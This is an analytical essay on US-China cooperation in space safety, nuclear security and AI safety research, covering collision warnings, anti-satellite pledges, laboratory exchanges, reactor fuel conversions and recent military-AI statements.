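The 2007 debris threatens China's satellites as much as anyone's, and there are now many more satellites for it to hit. Frank Rose, a former State Department official, wrote in a Brookings paper (2020) that the United States was tracking about 26,000 pieces of debris. About 3,400 satellites were in orbit in 2020, according to Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has* (2025). In early December 2026, Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* put the number of active satellites at 16,920.

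### The UN guidelines

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which decides by consensus and includes both countries, adopted seven guidelines on debris in June 2007, five months after China's anti-satellite test. Under the guidelines, states should release as little debris as possible in normal operations, design spacecraft not to break up, and limit the risk of collisions. After a mission, they should drain leftover fuel and batteries, which can explode, and clear dead craft out of low orbit and the high orbit that communications satellites use.

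Under the remaining guideline, states should avoid deliberate destruction that would leave long-lived debris. If they think it necessary, they should do it at an altitude low enough for the fragments to fall quickly. By that standard the American shot of 2008 was acceptable and the Chinese one of January 2007 was not, although it took place before the guidelines existed.

In 2019 the committee adopted 21 broader guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Several of them concern collisions. Under these, governments should exchange contact details, improve the accuracy of their orbital data, and check for close approaches before launch and during flight.

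Both countries accepted both sets of guidelines, which are voluntary. Some breaches are easy to see because radar can show that a rocket stage is still in orbit after it should have come down. At a space congress in Sydney in 2025, Bian Zhigang, the vice administrator of China's space agency, said China was committed to the sustainability guidelines. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* pointed out that Bian did not mention the growing number of Chinese rocket stages that will stay in orbit for more than 25 years, a limit that space agencies have long recommended. Some of those stages had already broken up or shed debris.

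### How a collision warning works

The United States runs the main warning service. A US military squadron collects observations from its radars and telescopes and keeps a catalogue of everything it can track, much of which it publishes on the website Space-Track. Computers work out each object's orbit from its recent positions and project it forward. Forecasts are less accurate further into the future because the density of the upper atmosphere changes and satellites manoeuvre.

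The computers then compare the projected paths and pick out close approaches, which operators call conjunctions. In the 1990s NASA drew an imaginary box around the space shuttle that extended 25 kilometres ahead and behind and five kilometres in the other directions. Between ten and thirty objects entered it each day, and NASA rechecked each one with a more accurate method.

Distance alone is a poor guide to the danger, since the forecast may be wrong by more than the predicted gap. Operators therefore estimate a probability. If the likely error is the same in every direction, and much larger than the satellites, the chance of a collision is roughly

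P = (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted distance at closest approach, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of the forecast error.

Suppose two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres will pass 400 metres apart, and the forecast error is 200 metres. The first part of the formula gives 100/80,000, or 0.00125, and the second gives about 0.135. Their product, the probability of collision, is 0.00017, or about 1 in 5,900. This is above 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for moving, so the operator should plan to move.

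With the same predicted distance, a different forecast error gives a very different answer.

| Forecast error | Chance of collision | At a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 metres | about 1 in 600,000 | Stay |
| 200 metres | about 1 in 5,900 | Move |
| 2,000 metres | about 1 in 82,000 | Stay |

In the first row, better tracking has shown that the satellites will almost certainly miss each other. In the last row, the tracking is so poor that they could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres, so the chance that they are in exactly the same place is small. A careful operator would ask for more observations before relying on that low number.

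Next, the squadron sends the operator a message, usually by email, with the time, the distance and the quality of the tracking. The squadron cannot order anyone to move a satellite. According to Minter, the European Space Agency's operations centre receives hundreds of these emails a day, and in 2019 SpaceX missed several about a 1 in 1,000 collision risk to one of its satellites.

The operator usually waits a day or so for better data, then decides whether to move the satellite. Moving uses fuel and interrupts work, but a small push is enough. A speed change of one centimetre per second, made a day before the encounter, shifts the satellite about 2.6 kilometres along its orbit by then. The operator checks that the new path is clear and tells the other side. Operators need to agree on which satellite will stay on course, because if both moved without coordinating, they could end up on a new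 collision course.

Deciding which object should move is simpler when one of them is debris, because debris cannot maneuver. In the spring of 2025, the International Space Station fired a docked spacecraft's thrusters for three and a half minutes to avoid a piece of a Chinese rocket launched in 2005, according to NASA's *Station Maneuvers to Avoid Orbital Debris* (2025).

### From faxes to a direct link

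The United States sent China collision warnings long before the two countries had a proper channel for doing so. In one year in the early 2010s it sent 147 to China and 252 to Russia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Avoiding Space Collisions*. Washington had a selfish reason to send them, since a Chinese satellite that broke up would endanger American ones.

According to War on the Rocks' *Renew Space Dialogue with China* (2022), the only way to warn China of one possible collision in 2013 was to send a fax and hope that somebody read it. Defense News' *China US Space Relations See Small but Important Step* (2014) reports that warnings usually went from the US military to the State Department, then to China's foreign ministry, and then to the satellite's operators. General John Hyten, who then led US Air Force Space Command, said this sometimes took too long. Most other governments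 and companies received their warnings directly.

In 2014, after the two governments had discussed the problem at their annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue, China formally asked to receive the data directly too. The Diplomat's *US Air Force to Share Space Data Directly With China* (2014) suggested that direct sharing would also give the United States a better idea of how China used the information. Hyten said only the address and the speed would change. A direct link followed in 2015. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space*, officials told the Financial Times that each side could also use the link to discuss plans that might affect the other's operations in space.

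The two governments also started a Civil Space Dialogue in 2015 and held a Space Security Exchange in May and December 2016, with Rose chairing the American side. Rose called the exchange "a real discussion rather than just an exchange of talking points". Neither group met between 2017 and early 2022, when an article in *War on the Rocks* called for reviving them.

The United States kept sending collision warnings after the talks stopped, because it could do so without Beijing's help. But nearly all the communication was one-way. Lieutenant General John Shaw, then the deputy commander of US Space Command, said that Space-Track had "a couple" of Chinese email addresses on file and that nobody ever replied, according to Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit*. The Defense Telephone Link had much the same problem, but a Chinese satellite operator could act on a collision warning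 without answering it.

### China's complaint about Starlink

In a formal note to the UN, *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (2021), the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations said that China's space station had to dodge a Starlink satellite on 1 July and another on 21 October. Starlink satellites provide internet access and belong to the American company SpaceX. China cited two articles of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, one requiring states to report dangers to astronauts and the other making them responsible for what their private companies do in space.

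The US government replied in January 2022 that Space Command had sent no emergency warning because it had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. The US government also said it knew of no attempt by China to get in touch.

The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell checked the public orbital data and concluded that both encounters were real. In October the second satellite would have passed within a kilometre of the station. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) noted that this was well inside the 50 by 50 by 4 kilometre box that NASA uses for its own station. NASA does not automatically move its station when an object enters the box, but flight controllers would at least have studied the approach.

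Both governments may have been right by their own measures, since a pass within a kilometre can still carry a small probability of collision. But in October the Starlink satellite was still climbing to its working orbit and firing its engine continuously, as China pointed out in its note, so a probability calculated from its last known path was of little use. SpaceX knew the satellite's planned path, and China needed that more than it needed American radar data. William Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese station and gave the information to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after".

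McDowell also found that both spacecraft seemed to have moved at around the same time in July, apparently without any contact between their operators. They passed safely, but two satellites can collide if each moves to avoid the other without coordinating.

The governments then disagreed about who had failed to communicate. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that China had emailed the United States several times after the incidents and got no reply. American officials told Breaking Defense in February 2022 that they had no record of the emails. Both accounts could be true if the emails went to an address that nobody read. Zhao also said that Washington could not decide alone how close is too close, and Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, an American space sustainability group, agreed.

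Zhao offered to set up a long-term channel, and the Americans answered that China should use the contacts it already had. But the dispute led China to start publishing its station's orbit every day that month, so other operators could see roughly where it was.

### The message of October 2025

Contact improved slowly after that. In April 2024, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that China had raised two space safety matters with the United States on its own initiative in the previous six months (Breaking Defense, *China has reached out to US on orbital safety amid thawing comms freeze*, 2024). Those six months came soon after the Biden–Xi meeting in San Francisco, which suggests that the thaw in military contacts helped.

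In early October 2025, China's space agency warned NASA of a possible collision between their satellites and recommended that NASA's satellite stay on course while China's maneuvered. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said this had never happened before (Werner, 2025, *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*). NASA had sent China such warnings for years, often without an answer, and China once maneuvered its satellite after NASA had asked it not to.

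The Space Review reported that people at the Sydney congress were unsure why China had changed. China might have become more interested in sustainability, or it might have had more to lose because Chinese companies were starting to launch thousands of satellites. The second would be a more dependable reason to cooperate, since China's stake in safe orbits will grow as it launches more satellites.

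One message between the two countries' space agencies does not ensure that their companies will coordinate. On 12 December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. The Chinese launch company, CAS Space, replied that it checks its launch times against known objects and that the close pass happened almost two days after its rocket released the satellites. It said it would work with the satellites' operators.

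Operators often do not know whom to call. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company GalaxySpace said in Sydney that operators know whom to contact about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. Amazon had contact details for only half of the roughly 1,500 satellites that cross the orbits of its own network. When its staff telephoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered thought they were calling about an Amazon order.

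### The Wolf Amendment

US law makes it harder for NASA than for the US military to talk to China. Since 2011, Congress has included in its annual spending laws a clause named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to cooperate or "coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese companies. NASA can make an exception if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress, 30 days ahead, that the activity would not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA officials needed such a certification even to attend the Civil Space Dialogue. The ban does not cover multilateral meetings.

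According to the chapter by Weeden and the Chinese scholar Xiao He in Tanner and Wang, supporters of the amendment worry mainly about espionage and about the PLA's role in China's space program. The PLA is so involved in all of China's space activities that anything NASA teaches a Chinese partner could reach the military. Some supporters also think China should earn cooperation by improving its record on human rights and religious freedom.

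Opponents reply that the exclusion did not stop China from developing its own programme and only pushed it towards other partners. China now has its own space station. Weeden and Xiao add that when civilian agencies cannot cooperate, only the militaries are left to talk, and military talks are better at preventing crises than at building a good relationship.

Supporters of restricting US-China space cooperation have a reasonable case on joint missions, because engineers who build a spacecraft together learn how the other side's hardware works. Their case is much weaker on collision warnings. The United States already publishes most of the orbits it tracks, and an operator reveals very little by saying which way its satellite will move. A very precise warning could reveal how good American sensors are, but the sender can make it less precise.

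The amendment has not stopped safety work altogether. In early 2021, NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged orbital data to keep China's first Mars probe from colliding with NASA's spacecraft in orbit there. But both agencies knew months ahead that the probe was coming. A collision warning in Earth orbit may come only three days ahead, so a certification that takes 30 days is too slow unless NASA has already arranged a standing approval. Drew said that political and legal reasons had kept contact between the two agencies "extremely crude". Congress exempted search and rescue from section 1201, and supporters of the amendment would give up almost nothing by accepting a similar exemption for collision warnings.

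### Pledges about anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. More than thirty other countries later made the same promise.

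In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to pledge, as the United States already had, not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. Beijing objected that the pledge covers only one kind of test and leaves a state free to develop, keep and use the weapons.

The United States gave up little by making this promise. It had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a ship-launched missile interceptor, and it can still test such interceptors against missiles. But other states can check the promise without American help, which is true of few arrangements between the United States and China. A destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of fragments that foreign radars can count.

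China's conduct since 2007 has been closer to the promise than its vote was. It has kept testing anti-satellite weapons, and a launch in May 2013 alarmed American officials because the weapon seemed able to reach the orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where the United States keeps its missile-warning satellites. But China is not known to have destroyed another satellite. Its officers have evidently found that they can learn most of what they need from a near miss or from a target that falls back to Earth.

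In China's latest test, in late October 2026, the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from the ground, according to Fakti's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, which summarized a Reuters report. Nobody has confirmed a hit. *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reported that the test left no dangerous debris field. The American promise covers only missiles launched from the Earth that destroy satellites, so the United States could carry out the same test without breaking it.

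### The draft treaty on weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not expressly ban conventional weapons there. China and Russia proposed another treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Under it, the parties would place no weapons in outer space and would not use force against each other's satellites.

Weeden and Xiao explain that the United States has two main objections to the treaty. The first is that nobody could verify it. Many satellites could serve as weapons, including any that can manoeuvre close to another one. In 2010 a Chinese satellite approached a second Chinese satellite and probably bumped it, and the United States has flown similar missions. These manoeuvres may be practice for repairs, inspection or attack, and they look the same from the ground. Inspectors would have to examine satellites before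 launch, which neither military is likely to allow.

The second objection is that the ban would apply only to weapons in orbit. It would rule out American missile interceptors in space but let China keep and test its ground-launched missiles. Even China's January 2007 test would have been legal under the draft, because the satellite was its own.

Xiao describes a Chinese suspicion that the United States will accept no limits while it is ahead, and that China may have to build its own weapons to gain bargaining power. That reasoning would give the treaty's supporters a reason to build the weapons they propose to ban. Each country has offered to limit the weapons that matter more to the other. The American promise covers missiles fired from the ground, in which China has invested heavily, and the Chinese draft treaty covers weapons in orbit, where Beijing fears an American lead.

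Both countries now have weapons in orbit. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States operates "on-orbit space control weapons". Experts quoted by *Mint* thought these were probably jammers. The draft would still ban them, because its definition includes devices that disrupt a satellite's normal functioning. The ban would also cover China's October test. When reporters asked about that test in December, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated China's call for a legally binding agreement, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*.

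These weapons make accidents more dangerous. Both countries use satellites to detect missile launches, and *War on the Rocks* warned in 2022 that either government could mistake a breakdown or a collision with debris for an attack on those satellites and the first move in a nuclear war. A quick message explaining what had happened could help, but the most encouraging exchange so far, in October 2025, was between two civilian agencies. The PLA, which would operate any Chinese weapons in orbit, had no announced role in it.

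## Technical help on nuclear safety and security

Nuclear safety is the field where the United States has come closest to teaching China how to handle a dangerous technology. Since 1984, American laboratories have helped Chinese specialists guard and account for nuclear material, and the two countries have worked together to remove weapons-grade fuel from reactors in Africa. But Washington has refused to help make China's nuclear weapons safer.

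### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. A higher command holds the code and releases it only with an order to use the weapon. A thief or a rogue officer could therefore have the weapon and still be unable to set it off. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed in Europe in 1962. The first ones were fairly simple combination locks, but later ones sit deep inside the weapon, where they are much harder to bypass.

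The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and that these early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. Soviet engineers could build their own version without letting Americans look inside a Soviet warhead.

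In 1982, China asked the US for help with permissive action links (PALs), which guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It sent the request through Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who was visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. The US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and built up its contacts with China, so he has an interest in defending them.

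The department's legal reason was weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. American secrecy law was probably a bigger obstacle, because explaining a modern PAL means describing some of the weapon around it.

In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists raised the subject again in broader terms. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which means a warhead produces no significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also apparently lacked insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact. Hecker recommended weapon safety as one of four subjects for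 cooperation, and his Chinese hosts were particularly keen on it, but the State Department left it out. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

### The laboratory exchanges

The contacts grew out of a friendship between Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Ray Nix, who worked alongside each other in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix later joined Los Alamos, and Yang visited the laboratory in 1978. Yang spent the next sixteen years bringing the two countries' weapons scientists together. At first, few Americans knew how close he was to the founders of China's bomb programme.

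In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Three of the five worked with American intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Energy Department refused. American officers often complained that the PLA took more than it gave, but in this case China showed more than it was allowed to see.

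The exchanges became official in July 1994, when the State Department asked the Energy Department to set them up (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). That October, Hecker took four colleagues to CAEP's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. Their hosts listed eight proposed subjects, including shock-wave physics, laser fusion, computational physics and neutron scattering, with nuclear safeguards near the bottom. Washington approved a much narrower programme, covering the protection of nuclear materials, ways of verifying arms agreements, cooperative monitoring, export controls, and energy and the environment. Officials from six government bodies oversaw it.

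Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The high point came in June 1998, when the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. In such a system, barriers and alarms keep thieves out. Staff measure radiation through a container's wall to check how much uranium or plutonium is inside without opening it, and they keep records that show when any is missing. The demonstration took place at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which by then did civilian work.

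China gained practical skills from this and earlier contacts. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they later founded China's system for accounting for nuclear material. Hecker found safety and security at the Beijing institute lax or non-existent in 1994 and says they have changed dramatically since. The Americans learned about a weapons programme that had been almost completely closed to them.

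Only the people inside a facility can be sure that its guards are alert and its records accurate, so it is hard to check from a distance whether this kind of help has worked. Hecker believes that CAEP's own sites also became more secure by learning from the civilian institute, but admits that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, an American warhead carried on submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads.

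The committee's 1999 report concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. In March that year the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but says that in the nearly thirty years since, nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

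A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more careful verdict in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its work by showing which approaches were worth pursuing. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also saw possible value in the laboratory contacts and wanted the government to assess them separately. Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox Report more harshly, saying some of its important facts were wrong.

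The workshops could not have been the source of the informant's material, because the CIA received it in 1995 and the workshops started in 1996. The earlier visits began in 1978, so the dates alone do not rule them out. A reply from the American side, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, disputes the suggestion that weapons scientists had been meeting without control and says that elaborate controls were in place from the start.

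The programme ended anyway. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and China stopped dealing with the Energy Department's laboratories for the next few years.

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who was then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, insisted on a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, got the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly for personal reasons. The Chinese public knew very little about the weapons programme, and many people believed the Cox Report. The programme's pioneers were hurt that even friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government later gave them honours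 and medals at a gala.

The two sides also wanted different things. Hu said that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related subjects. The rest were mainly there to maintain the weapons, and they hoped to collaborate on basic science.

### The centre in Beijing

Since CAEP was off limits, the Americans worked with China's civilian nuclear agencies. Before the 2008 Olympics, they helped improve security at eleven facilities that held radioactive sources and remove thousands of other sources, which terrorists could have used to spread contamination.

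The largest result was a training centre that Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in January 2011 to build together. It opened outside Beijing in March 2016, funded by both countries and able to train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the region, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes courses on testing security equipment, detecting intruders, training armed response teams and stopping smugglers. When the centre opened, the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* said the two countries had made progress in every area "except the one that arguably matters most: the military sector".

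Since then rivalry has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", according to NTI (2026). The centre still operates under Chinese management, and in July 2026 it hosted a meeting of experts from both countries, the latest in a series that began in 2018. The experts agreed that people must stay involved in every decision that AI helps to make in a nuclear facility. They could not commit their governments, though Xi and Biden had said something similar in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

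### Chinese-built reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

China had sold small research reactors to five countries, including Ghana and Nigeria. Each produces about 30 kilowatts of heat, and universities use them for research and teaching. The reactors ran on highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, and the fuel in Ghana was 90.2 percent. Uranium below 20 percent counts as low-enriched and is not practical for a bomb.

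Converting a reactor means designing a new core that does the same work with low-enriched fuel. Experts from the United States, China and Ghana, working under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first calculated whether Ghana's reactor could run safely on such fuel. China made and shipped the fuel, and the team finished the conversion on 13 July 2017. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, NNSA (2017), reports that this was the first reactor of its type converted outside China and that it followed more than a decade of technical and political work. About a kilogram of the old fuel went back to China in August.

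Nigeria followed in 2018, with fuel enriched to 13 percent. According to NNSA (2018), inspectors from the IAEA and experts from the United States, China, Russia and the Czech Republic watched workers load the old fuel into a cask, which a cargo plane carried to China. The militant group Boko Haram was active in the region, which added to the urgency. Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material out* (2019) reports that the operation went ahead hours after President Trump threatened China with a bigger American nuclear arsenal.

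The security gain from each reactor was small. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so a thief would have needed many such cores. But even a kilogram would have helped, and the IAEA says that the new fuel did not affect Ghana's research.

Cooperation was easier in Africa than in China, partly because neither government had to open one of its own sites. China had designed the reactors and so took part as the expert, whereas in the laboratory exchanges it had come to learn and was later accused of theft. The host countries wanted the work done and the IAEA ran it, so neither the US nor China appeared to be doing the other a favour. The result was also easy to confirm by checking that the fuel was in the cask.

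The easier conversions may also have come first. *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel* lists four reactors of this type that still used highly enriched fuel after Nigeria's conversion, one each in China, Pakistan, Iran and Syria. Washington had far worse relations with Iran and Syria than with Ghana or Nigeria, and either government might well refuse American help.

### Ding's argument about simple and complex technologies

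The United States has shared some nuclear safety technologies with rivals and withheld others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in 2024 that the choice depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025). A rival can build its own version of a simple safety idea from a description. A complex technology has to fit into the rest of the rival's system, so engineers from both countries must work together closely, and each risks revealing things that its government wants to hide. Governments accept that risk only when they trust each other a good deal.

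Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was extremely low in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the idea of a coded lock for nuclear weapons was simple enough for the United States to share.

China's 1982 request fits less neatly. The two countries were then partners against the Soviet Union, and Washington would soon sell China torpedoes and radars, so complexity explains the refusal better than low trust does. The basic idea of the locks was public by then, so the Chinese were presumably asking for engineering details, and the locks had become far more intricate. Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia might have given China the help it wanted. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes started working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, which is the sort of deep contact Ding's theory requires, but the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

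The other cases suggest that complexity matters mainly because complex work often exposes secrets. Replacing a reactor core took years of complex joint engineering, but it succeeded in 2018, while relations were deteriorating fast, because a 30-kilowatt reactor has no secrets worth protecting. Systems for guarding nuclear material are much the same in power plants and weapons plants, so American experts were able to keep demonstrating them to China's civilian institute in 2005, when they could no longer work with CAEP. A government deciding whether it can safely help a rival should therefore consider what the work would reveal before considering how difficult it is.

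### When safety help strengthens a rival

Safety help can strengthen a rival even if it gives away no secrets. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes accidents less likely but slows a launch. If the United States had helped China build warheads that could not go off by accident or without a code, China could have kept more of them loaded and ready to fire, at less risk to itself. The United States would then have faced a lower risk of accidents but a force that could strike faster.

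The same work can also serve both safety and military power. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. CAEP carried out a test at Lop Nur the week he visited. Hui Zhang of Harvard University has since described it as a demonstration of principles for more advanced warheads, a step towards putting several on each missile. The scientists may have been sincere, since a test in July 1996 did demonstrate insensitive explosives. But American help in making the new warheads safer would also have helped China develop them.

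Hecker's own account partly supports critics of the exchanges. He thinks China mostly wanted to learn how American institutions do science and cared less about particular secrets. Chinese visitors studied how the laboratories worked, and Chinese scientists trained in the West brought home a way of tying experiments to computer codes, neither of which any secrecy rule would have stopped. CAEP rebuilt itself along American lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies needed to maintain warheads without testing them.

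Most of it, however, came through universities and open science. The official exchanges dealt with guarding and counting nuclear material, which does not make a warhead more powerful. Ending them did not slow China much, because CAEP could turn to Russian institutes, which worked with it on weapons-related science. The US government now says that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 600. The United States has also lost one of its few ways to see into the laboratories that develop them. On this evidence, the Cox Report's supporters were right that China was spying but wrong to treat the exchanges as the problem.

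### Sorting AI safety topics by risk

Bucknall and colleagues look for the same danger in AI safety research. They worry about methods that make a model both better behaved and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the kinds they prefer. A country that shares such a method may strengthen a rival's AI.

They distinguish four risks of joint work. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then consider these risks in four areas of research.

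| Area | Judgement | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power went into training a model | Easier | It confirms what a developer already claims, but inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Easier | They write down what both sides already know, though a government may bend standards in its own favour |
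| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software for safety research | Harder | A partner could use it for other purposes or tamper with it |
| Evaluations, such as testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon | Harder | Some tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons |

The ranking has exceptions. A shared framework for running tests may reveal nothing sensitive, and mathematical methods for proving that a model meets a specification might uncover abilities its developers did not know about. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that hidden back doors are more likely to be found. They do not want governments to give up on the harder areas.

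Evaluations most closely resemble the help that Washington refused China, because a partner must understand a dangerous ability in detail to test for it. Protocols resemble the simple description of a PAL. It is less certain that verification belongs among the easier areas. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s covered verification, monitoring and the counting of material, all of which would have rated low on these four risks, but an accusation about stolen warhead designs ended them. Bucknall and colleagues assess what joint work could technically give away, but a government also has to consider what its opponents at home will accuse it of giving away.

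## What the two governments have agreed about military AI

The United States and China have agreed to much less on military AI than the joint research that Bucknall and colleagues discuss. They published a sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024 and promised a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026. That November, an American minister described on television a rule from a meeting between the two governments, requiring humans to take part in military decisions. The Chinese account of the meeting contains no such rule.

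### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent the American team, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

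According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article, the 2024 Geneva talks produced the agreement on nuclear weapons later that year. The talks may have helped, but Washington was also pressing for such a commitment separately. In 2022 it had promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise.

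On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States conceded nothing, since its own policy already went further, but China had not publicly made this commitment before.

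The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It allows software to watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an attack is real, choose targets and draft the plan. A leader who had ten minutes to act and only the software's conclusions to rely on would still control the decision, at least formally. The American policy of 2022 also covers the information that reaches the president. Outsiders cannot check either promise, just as they could not check the 1998 promise about where missiles were aimed.

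Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the Lima sentence. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he proposes that the two governments agree on red lines and on detailed ways of assessing the risks. He would also include Britain, France and Russia. Washington and Beijing have not published anything that specific.

### The declaration neither country signed

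The third summit on the responsible use of military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 participating countries, 35 signed its declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but the United States and China did not. Both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. In 2024 the United States endorsed the second summit's document and China declined, so only the United States changed its position in 2026.

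Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, offered reasons for both refusals. In Jin's account, the United States did not want international rules to slow its deployment of military AI, and did not want to write standards with China. China, which was catching up, wanted room to develop its own systems and suspected that the rules would lock in a Western lead. Jin was describing American motives from a rival country, but attributed much the same motive to both governments, which was to avoid limits on their own military AI.

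Jin added two reasons that both countries shared. Military AI is so secret that compliance would be hard to verify, and each side feared that the other would cheat. The declaration was also too general to address autonomous weapons or battlefield errors. These objections apply at least as strongly to what the two governments have said to each other since, so they cannot be the whole explanation. A bilateral statement has the advantage that no third country helps write it.

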